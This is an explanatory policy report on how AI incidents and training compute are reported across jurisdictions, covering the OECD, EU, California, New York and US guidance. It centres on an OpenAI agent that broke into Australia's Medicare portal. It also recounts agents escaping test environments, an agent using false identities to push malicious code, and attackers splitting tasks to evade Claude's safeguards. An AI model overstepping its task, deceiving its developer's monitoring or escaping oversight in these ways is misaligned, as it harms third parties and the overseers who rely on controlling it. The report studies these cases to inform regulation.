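# Reporting AI incidents and computing power across borders: comparable data, access for international bodies, and compliance

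## What is reported, to whom, and why do countries want to compare it?

In AI reporting, companies that build or run AI systems give public authorities information about those systems. This includes events in which a system caused or nearly caused harm, and the computing power behind the system. Legal duties to report are recent. As of July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that only China and the European Union had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI (models, such as those behind chatbots, that handle many kinds of task). California and New York have since passed laws. Each government wrote its rules for its own regulators, but the developer, the data centre and the people affected may be in three different countries. A 2026 intrusion into an Australian government website shows in unusual detail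 how information travels in such cases.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, was training and testing an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. The model ran as an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps on its own, and it could search the web and run commands. According to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task asked for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI meant the model to answer from published statistics.

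Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most exact chronology, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. At around 4 or 5 in the morning of 19 June, Australian eastern time (still 18 June in the United States, the date most press accounts give), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for aggregate figures on Australia's universal health insurance, run by the agency Services Australia. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file.

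Nobody noticed the Medicare intrusion at first. In July, other OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI began reviewing its old training and evaluation runs. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, put the material at 50 petabytes in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, with AI flagging passages for people to examine. The review had found the Medicare intrusion by 12 August.

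A month later, at 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for security tip-offs from the public. The mailbox attracted hoaxes. Staff checked it once a day, as the responsible minister conceded in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. They read the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The same day, the agency alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber defence. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September in New York, while attending the UN General Assembly, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and for its handling of the response in *How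 we will do better for Australia* (2026).

### The four links of a reporting chain

Before one country can learn from an incident that began inside a company in another, someone must detect it, the company must report it, a national authority must record it where the right officials will see it, and then another government or an international body must learn of it. A report on computing power goes through the same steps, though the first is much easier.

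| Link | The Medicare breach | A report on computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | About 54 days; OpenAI's review of old logs found it, Australian monitoring did not | The developer counts its own operations and can estimate them before training starts |
| Company's report | About 30 days, ending in an email to a public mailbox | A filing to an authority, usually because a law sets a threshold |
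| National record | Five days to reach the cyber agency, nine to reach the Prime Minister's office | A register of developers, models or data centres |
| Other governments learn | About four more days, through a press conference | Depends on what the law lets the authority share |

The 84 days that Albanese complained OpenAI took include 54 days before the incident was discovered and 30 more before OpenAI notified the authorities. These delays call for different remedies. A legal deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened the second delay but done little about the first. OpenAI and Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to notify the authorities, and said they would welcome laws requiring it, according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing*.

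The whole chain depended on one company reading its own logs. Older reporting systems have more witnesses. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States, which estimated that 91% are reported to the aviation regulator, with at least ten other systems adding reports to those of the main one. Pilots, ground crews and air traffic staff can all notice a bird strike. When an AI agent gets into a poorly monitored server, its developer may be the only party with good records. But Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to spread along the supply chain as more firms build on these models, which would make detection more reliable.

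A report's contents also change as it is passed on. OpenAI's email of 10 September said that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys, but the later statement relayed by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The number of apparent breaches changed too. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's dealings with three other public bodies as apparently "entirely normal". According to OpenAI's fuller account, its agents used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and received configuration data and logs from a crime statistics service in New South Wales. An official would have counted one breach on 24 September, but could justify counting two or three from the statement of 28 September.

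### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Most international work starts from definitions by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that develops common policy standards. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human rights or laws that protect basic rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. Incidents can involve psychological harm, financial harm, or copyright violations during a model's training. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

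A near miss is an event that almost caused harm. The agent's failed attempt to get past the access controls of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare is a fair example. The OECD classifies near misses as hazards. Wei and Heim classify them as incidents, which they define as events that caused harm or could have. They define a hazard as a condition that exists before anything happens. In the Medicare case, the hazards under their definition would be a model running without its usual safeguards and a portal that accepted commands from strangers.

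The difference affects how countries would classify the breach itself. Marles called its impact "relatively minor", and investigators found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Under the Wei and Heim definition it is still an incident. Under the OECD's, it is an incident only if unauthorised entry to a government server, with a stray file left behind, counts as harm to property or a breach of a rights-protecting law. A strict reader would say it does not and record a hazard. Both readings are reasonable, so two countries that adopted the same text could still classify the same event differently.

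### Compute: an amount and a rate

Officials measure computing power, or compute, in two units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.7. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a speed. A clerk who does one such multiplication a second on a pocket calculator works at 1 FLOP/s and completes 28,800 FLOP in an eight-hour day. A high-end AI chip performs around 10^15 operations (a one followed by fifteen zeros) in a second, which would take the clerk about 32 million years of nonstop work.

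Training compute is an amount, in FLOP: all the arithmetic that a developer spent on adjusting a model to its data. It is a fact about the model's past and stays with the model wherever people later run it. Capacity is a rate, in FLOP/s. It belongs to a building full of chips, and it is there whether those chips are training a model, answering customers' questions or standing idle. Time connects the two:

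training compute = capacity × time × share of the capacity actually achieved

A data centre with 20,000 such chips can perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At full speed, it would need 5 million seconds, or about 58 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP, the figure at which California's law begins to apply. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, and at one third of it the job would take nearly six months. Anyone who knows a site's capacity and the dates can therefore work out the most training the site could have done, but not whether any training took place.

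### Why governments want both

The first use of incident reports is early warning. Services Australia could have closed the hole in its portal in June if it had known about it, and any other government with a similar reporting tool could have checked its own. For early warning, speed matters more than polish. K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said in The Straits Times' *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (2026) that his and other governments wanted to hear about incidents "in real time", because the companies know first.

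Learning from failures requires slower and franker reports. Wei and Heim list several uses for them: developers fix systems so that a harm does not recur, researchers spot new risks and test whether safeguards work, and insurers estimate what to charge. Reports of near misses help with most of these because they expose a weakness without anyone being harmed. But a government may also want reports in order to punish, and Wei and Heim found that systems serving both purposes are rare in the nine safety-critical industries they studied, which include aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. A company that expects a fine has little reason to volunteer its mistakes. So if one country keeps an AI incident register to learn from failures and another keeps one to punish offences, they may receive quite different reports from the same firm.

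Governments can use compute reports for other purposes. One is to decide which developers a rule covers. Lawmakers have no agreed way of measuring how dangerous a model is, so they use training compute as a rough stand-in, partly because a company can estimate it before the model exists. Another is to check whether states are keeping an agreement. If governments ever agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would want to know how much compute the others had used to train their models and where the chips that could be used to break the limit were, and incident reports would be of little help with this.

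Compute thresholds help determine which developers must report incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations and attaches incident duties to that status. A company whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore have to report incidents in Europe but not under the Californian rule. If a developer undercounts its compute and places itself below the threshold, its incidents go missing from the record. Some incidents have no developer above the threshold to report them. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister of state, pointed out in The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S'pore government agencies* that many people can download open-weight models, which anyone may run and modify, and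 adapt them for bad purposes.

### Identical rules, mappable rules, comparable statistics

Calls for countries to harmonise their reporting mix up three aims, and meeting one does not deliver the others.

Under identical rules, every country would require the same reports on the same events by the same deadline. Lehane, speaking for OpenAI, argued for common international standards but would let each government set its own deadlines because, he said, some want a deep analysis before a company reports and others want to know at once. A company that answers to many regulators has its own reasons to prefer a single standard, but the disagreement he describes is real. The Medicare email, which included a mistaken or premature line about credentials, shows that early reports can be less accurate.

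Mappable rules are less demanding, because each country keeps its own law and only has to record enough detail for someone to convert its records into another country's terms. Suppose one country measures delay from the event and its neighbour measures it from discovery. The Medicare breach is then an 84-day case in the first and a 30-day case in the second, but converting between them is trivial if both forms ask for both dates. The OECD aims for roughly this. Its plain-language guide to the definitions, *Name it to tame it*, describes shared reference points for regulators, with each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards it covers. Conversion is impossible when a country has no record of an event. A country that collects only events with actual harm, for example, has no entry for the failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare. Compute records also need enough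 detail. An official can convert chip counts into FLOP/s if the register lists the type of chip, but has to guess if it lists only the megawatts of electricity that a site draws.

Comparable statistics are the hardest to get because a difference between two countries' totals has to reflect a difference in what happened. On 6 October 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, told parliament that government agencies had received no reports of attacks by unsupervised AI agents. Australia could have given the same answer on 9 September, although its own breach had happened almost twelve weeks earlier. Even identical laws would not have made the two zeros comparable, because each depended on what a foreign company had looked for and chosen to report.

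Public sources would have been no more useful in the Medicare case. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, but did not mention Medicare. Tom's Hardware noted that cases affecting outsiders go on a slower track. When OpenAI finds an incident in its review of old runs, it also lets the affected organisation decide whether to be named publicly, so the incident may be recorded without a country. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers its cases from news reports, so it could not have included this one until Albanese spoke. Totals for computing capacity can be wrong even when nothing is kept secret. A company based in one country may own chips in a second and rent them to a developer in a third. If one government counts chips by where the owner is based, another by where the chips are and another by where the developer is,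 the same chips may be counted three times or not at all.

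## Which AI events must be reported under different countries' rules?

Most laws that require AI incident reports oblige a company to notify an authority only after one of its systems has caused serious harm, by killing or injuring somebody or doing damage on a large scale. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal did neither, and very few of the rules that existed in 2026 would have required OpenAI to report it. Whether an event must be reported often depends on a few words in a definition.

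### The OECD's scale of severity

The OECD also defines categories more severe than the incident and the hazard, though its definitions don't bind companies. Perset and Aranda define a serious AI incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. They define an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. A serious hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

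The definitions do not specify how severe an incident must be to count as "serious," because the threshold depends on context and each jurisdiction may set it differently. They cover a series of events as well as a single event, because several small incidents can add up to a serious one.

### Two sets of duties in the European Union

The OECD aligned its definition of a serious incident with a draft of the EU's AI Act, so the two definitions are similar. Article 3(49) of the Act, as passed, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", or serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield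 and colleagues, 2026) groups the Act's definition with those that require actual harm and exclude near misses.

The OECD's item on fundamental rights requires a serious breach, while the EU's does not say the breach must be serious. On a plain reading, the EU item could cover a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects a few applicants because of their age.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report events that meet this definition to a national market surveillance authority. "High-risk" is the Act's term for AI in uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and the provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for everything else.

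The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 therefore has little to apply to before the first of those dates. In January 2026, before this change, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz expected the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 to apply from August 2026 (*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, 2026).

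Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". The Commission's Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for these reports, as in Article 73. It adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights. Developers that do not sign are still bound by Article 55.

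### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". Paraphrases of the term easily lose its conditions, so the statute's own words matter. Any of these four counts:

1. Access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, or changing or copying them, if this "results in death or bodily injury".
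2. Harm that occurs because a "catastrophic risk" has become real.
3. "Loss of control" of a frontier model, if somebody dies or is injured because of it.
4. A frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test meant to provoke it, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

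A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

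The first three items apply only after somebody has suffered harm. Only the fourth can apply earlier, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, and it is narrow. For example, an agent that hides a harmless shortcut from its developer's monitoring software has used deception, but the developer could reasonably conclude that this did not materially raise the risk of 50 deaths.

A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These rules also cover incidents during a company's internal use of a model, and the developer must state in the report whether the incident involved internal use. The public can also file reports. Separately, large developers must send the office summaries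 of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries cover possible harms, so they don't replace incident reports.

The bill defines the same term again in its chapter on whistleblowers. There the item on model weights also includes "damage to, or loss of, property", and it applies to foundation models (general models trained on broad data) of any size. This wording helps determine which employees the chapter protects, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not widen what a company must report.

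Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices in implementing its law will have effects elsewhere. New York has already copied California's definition. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied reporting to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the amended Act instead uses California's term and its four items. New York's deadline is shorter than California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

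### Control incidents in the US guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. Their document, NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean the most advanced AI systems.

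The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to define the task or keep humans in charge. An occurrence can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

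"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them (prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat a model with an intentionally planted backdoor the same way. Two agents could therefore break into the same server by the same route, and only one break-in would be a control incident. The developer may have to go through the logs to tell which kind of break-in occurred.

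The agencies compare their definition with the existing US definition of a cybersecurity incident. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that operates physical machinery without authorisation, contacts outsiders or makes unauthorised payments.

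National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises three reporting practices. Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders. They should also meet their legal reporting duties. After that, they can voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, focusing on what the agent did without authorisation and why.

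In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed and that the definition excludes prompt injection. He co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Notifying victims is one of the ten practices, which partly answers his first objection, but the practices are voluntary and victims have no right to insist on them.

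A provision in California's law could in theory connect the two systems. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent or stricter. The October guidance would be a poor candidate. Many control incidents hurt nobody and would not concern California. The case that concerns California most, a terrorist using a model to design a weapon, is not a control incident because the terrorist instructed the model.

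### Cybersecurity laws and South Korea's AI Basic Act

Some AI events fall under cybersecurity rules. China's Administrative Measures for National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting, which took effect on 1 November 2025, require network operators to report incidents above a certain severity within one hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for most others. These deadlines are far shorter than those in any of the AI laws.

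The United States is preparing a comparable rule under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), it would cover companies in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, unless they count as small businesses. Covered companies would have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred. The rule was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and its final terms were unknown.

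South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above a compute threshold to set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the science ministry. The results show the ministry whether a company is prepared, but they are not reports on individual incidents with a deadline for each.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | In force in late 2026? |
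|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | Serious incident | Yes | 2, 10 or 15 days | No; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Usually; the theft of weights is enough under the Code | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Yes |
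| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if danger is imminent | Critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | State authorities | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours | No; from 1 January 2027 |
| US control-incident guidance | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | Affected parties, then NIST and the NSA | Control incident or near miss | No | None in law | Voluntary |
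| US CIRCIA rule | Larger companies in critical sectors | CISA | Substantial cyber incident | Yes, to systems or information | 72 hours | No |
| China, cybersecurity measures | Network operators | Cyberspace, sector or police authorities | Cyber incident above a set grade | Yes, graded by scale | 1 to 4 hours | Yes |

### Stolen weights and no known harm

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights from a Californian company's servers, and nobody ever sees the copy in use.

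The company need not report the theft of its model weights to California unless somebody dies or is injured as a result, which would bring the theft under the first item of the state's definition. The company might value the weights at more than a billion dollars, and the statute counts intangible property, but the definition of catastrophic risk also requires the model to have helped with a weapon, acted without oversight or evaded control. Copying the weights does not meet that condition. The result is the same under New York's definition.

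If the company has signed the EU Code of Practice and offers the model in Europe, it has five days to make an initial report of the theft. California would receive a report only if the thieves later did enough damage. The pending CIRCIA rule would probably require a report to CISA too, since a large AI developer belongs to the information technology sector and the theft is a serious loss of confidentiality. In China, whether the company had to report would depend on the grade that officials gave the incident.

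Under the US guidance, the type of incident depends on who copied the weights. Theft by people is a cybersecurity incident. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside server without instructions, it is a control incident, and the agencies advise developers to pay particular attention to channels that would allow this. The OECD would probably class the human theft as a hazard. Its list of harms includes lost intellectual property, but this loss did not result from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system.

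The company's employees may be free to report an event that the company itself does not have to report. California protects covered employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If the stolen model could help someone build a biological weapon, a safety researcher could have good grounds to report the theft even if the company had lawfully kept it to itself.

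### An agent in a foreign government's portal

None of California's four items covers the Medicare intrusion. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below a billion dollars, and no one has reported that the agent deceived OpenAI's own monitoring when it got past the portal's protections. The items didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in in July either. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considered the omission a mistake. OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring for models that bypass a third party's security controls, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026), published on 22 August. By then, OpenAI's own review had found the Medicare intrusion, but the company had not yet told Australia.

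European law would not have helped much, because the agent was not a high-risk system, the server was outside the EU, and the files held no patient records as far as investigators could tell. If the portal had belonged to an EU member state and contained patients' data, the item about fundamental rights might have applied, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. It is harder to say whether the duties for general-purpose models would extend to an unreleased experiment.

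Cybersecurity laws generally require the organisation whose system was attacked to report the attack. An organisation can report only what it notices, and Services Australia had not noticed anything.

Only the October guidance fits the case well. The agent acted without instructions and went beyond its task, and the guidance's definition does not depend on what the files contained. The agent's failed attempt to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare would be at least a control near-miss. It could also be an incident in its own right, since the attempt itself may have broken the limits of the task. But the guidance appeared four months after the intrusion and creates no legal duty. An American developer whose agent did the same thing today could comply with every state and federal AI reporting law without notifying the foreign government.

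### The dispute over near misses

Researchers and companies disagree about whether the law should require reports of near misses. In work for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Sidhu and colleagues discuss, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase propose mandatory reporting of near misses and of all incidents, whatever their severity. Supporters of a wide scope argue that it lets regulators see new risks early. It can also expose harms that look trivial individually but become severe in aggregate.

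In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity exercise with access to the open internet. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute published its account of the near miss on 4 August and later described stronger network isolation and real-time monitoring. Other laboratories could use this information to check their own test environments without first having an accident. Nothing in the Californian or EU definitions would clearly have required the institute to disclose it.

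Opponents worry about the volume of reports, which companies would have to write and authorities would have to read. At the British rate, a laboratory that ran 10,000 similar tests a year would have about 800 runs to write up. That rate comes from a deliberately bad case, since the institute had disabled some safeguards to see what the agents could do, and ordinary products should misbehave much less often. Still, Sidhu and colleagues note that people who check automated safety alerts already struggle with their number, and that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, although other high-risk industries do.

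CIRCIA's history gives some support to the complaint about cost. Congress passed the law in 2022, CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, and the agency missed its September 2026 target for finishing it. MeriTalk reports that commenters had asked for lighter burdens, clearer definitions and a better fit with other federal reporting rules. That dispute concerned substantial incidents that had already happened, so a duty to report every near miss could meet at least as much resistance. Eurasia Review warns that if only the largest laboratories can afford the work, smaller teams will find and share fewer failures. It recommends common templates, shared testing facilities and narrow disclosure rules.

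According to a National Law Review article, the new US definitions will probably appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and demands for evidence in lawsuits. The guidance calls for companies to keep extensive logs and write reports after an incident but does not address legal privilege, so the article advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct their investigations. A company's record of a near miss may later be used as evidence against it. California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law, so journalists and competitors cannot get them by filing a request, but this exemption does not necessarily keep them out of court.

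Part of the disagreement comes from treating "near miss" as a single category. A duty to report everything that might have caused harm would be so vague that reasonable engineers would apply it differently. A duty to report particular actions, such as an agent leaving its test environment or getting past an outsider's security controls, would be much easier to follow. A company can establish these facts from its logs without predicting what might have happened next. OpenAI's proposal for California and the definition of a control incident both move toward this approach, although the word "significant" is still open to interpretation. A rule like this would have covered the Medicare intrusion and, if it applied to evaluators as well as developers, the British test. It would have left out thousands of routine false alarms.

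### Harms with several systems behind them

All of these rules work best when one company's system causes one event. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that the draft guidelines for Article 73 assume this is the case. One of their examples is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any explicit agreement. Each program may have been working as its owner intended. Neither the software suppliers nor the petrol stations would find a malfunction in their records, and a driver who paid a few cents too much would not know that an AI system was involved.

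They raise a second problem, harm that builds up over many small steps. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that state-linked attackers had used its Claude models against critical industries by splitting the operation into tasks that each looked innocent. No single task would clearly have been a reportable event under the draft. The authors want the guidelines to explicitly include cumulative harms and interactions between systems, as well as reporting channels for users, researchers, civil society groups and whistleblowers. The draft gave none of these groups a structured way to report.

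Their critique is strongest on interactions between AI systems, and other definitions already contain wording that would fix the problem. The OECD's definition of an incident expressly includes events arising from interactions between two or more AI systems, and the US definition of a control incident covers "one or more" agents. Article 3(49) refers to "an AI system", but it also includes harm that the system causes indirectly, so the Commission could probably clarify the point in its guidelines without changing the law. Some of their other examples fit incident reporting less well. They cite a Russian network called Pravda that planted propaganda where AI models would pick it up. That may well damage public debate, but it is difficult to say what event a provider would report, or what date it would give.

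Better wording would still leave open who has to report. When many agents belong to one developer, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, the developer can see them all and has no excuse for not reporting. In the fuel market, each supplier sees only its own program's prices. If every supplier had to report its share of a possible interaction, the authority would receive many reports that each described nothing wrong, and would have to compare them to find the harm.

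## Can a shared form make incident reports comparable?

Authorities can compare incident reports only if the reports record the same facts in the same way. In February 2025 the OECD published a common form for this purpose. It has 29 fields, and anyone can fill it in, from a regulator to a member of the public. But some of the fields needed to compare countries, including the country itself, are optional.

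### From 88 candidate fields to 29

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, built the form from four existing resources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems; the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of harms and near harms run by the Responsible AI Collaborative; the OECD's portal for product recalls, which gathers notices from 47 jurisdictions; and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM). Together they yielded 88 candidate fields, which the OECD calls criteria.

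Ten fields, including country and sector, are on the final list because they appear in at least three of the four resources. The drafters added 19 more to cover details the ten missed, such as who is submitting the report and how much harm the incident did. Anyone could repeat the count that produced the ten, but the 19 depended on the judgement of the drafters and the officials and experts they consulted.

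| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Mandatory fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; submitter; supporting material |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity; harm type |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | None |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | None |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | None |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | None |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | None |
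| Other information | 6 | 3 | None |

The drafters cut technical fields most heavily, keeping only four of the 25 candidate fields about training data and the model. Three of these are tick boxes with room for a short explanation, and the fourth covers the model's licence terms.

A reporter could complete all seven mandatory fields without stating when or where the incident happened, which system was involved or who made it. Most people would mention these facts in the description, but an official would have to extract them from free text, possibly in another language. The OECD kept most fields optional to make reporting quicker. That makes sense for a chatbot's version number, which a member of the public may not know, but nearly everyone who reports an incident knows the country and rough date.

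Fixed answers are easier to compare than free text. For severity, the reporter chooses among hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". For the link between the system and the incident, there are six named categories:

- The AI system directly caused the incident.
- It contributed to the incident.
- It failed to act when it should have.
- A person relied on it too much or misused it.
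- A developer, operator or user made an error.
- The system worked as intended but broke the law.

Reporters can tick several causes, since an incident often has more than one. They can also tick several levels of severity, which is harder to justify, because a report marked as both a hazard and a serious incident could not be counted under a single level.

The OECD standardised the contents of a report and left almost everything else to governments, including who must report, how quickly, and what happens next. Governments can also make more fields mandatory or ask companies with privileged access to a system for extra information. None of this harms comparability, because a country that collects more can still share the common part. Changing the lists of possible answers would do more damage. If one country split "physical harm" into injury and illness and another merged it with psychological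 harm, officials could convert the first country's records to the standard categories but not the second's.

### Adoption since 2025

No government appears to have adopted the framework as its official reporting form. The OECD's introduction to it, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, explains the benefits of adoption but names no adopter. Perset and colleagues argued that countries should align their reporting before setting up their schemes, because aligning them later would be costly. The European Commission and California have since gone ahead with their own schemes.

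India may also create its own categories. A white paper from the office of its Principal Scientific Adviser proposed a national database of AI incidents, according to Aryan's *Govt should consider national database for AI incidents* (2026). Public bodies, companies, researchers and civil society groups would submit reports, and an "India-specific risk taxonomy" would help officials analyse them. A local taxonomy is compatible with the OECD's form as long as the database also stores the common fields. Companies are creating categories too. OpenAI's disclosure framework of September 2026 covers unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, whether or not anyone came to harm, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The OECD form has a box for incidents linked to the interaction of several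 AI systems, but no specific option for unauthorised actions or escapes from oversight.

AIM is the obvious database to adopt the shared form. The OECD planned to let the public submit reports to it in the new format, and to tag incidents from the news with the same fields. Some of these fields were not new to AIM, which already recorded harm type, severity, affected groups and country before the form existed. In 2026, however, Sidhu and colleagues still described AIM as a monitor of news media, in contrast to the AIID and AIAAIC, two repositories that accept reports from the public.

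The OECD also runs the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which is easy to confuse with this one. The OECD relaunched it in May 2026, and more than 50 companies have pledged to complete it, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). Companies use it to describe how they manage risks, not to report incidents, so the pledges are no evidence that the incident form is widely used.

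### Taxonomies of causes and of harms

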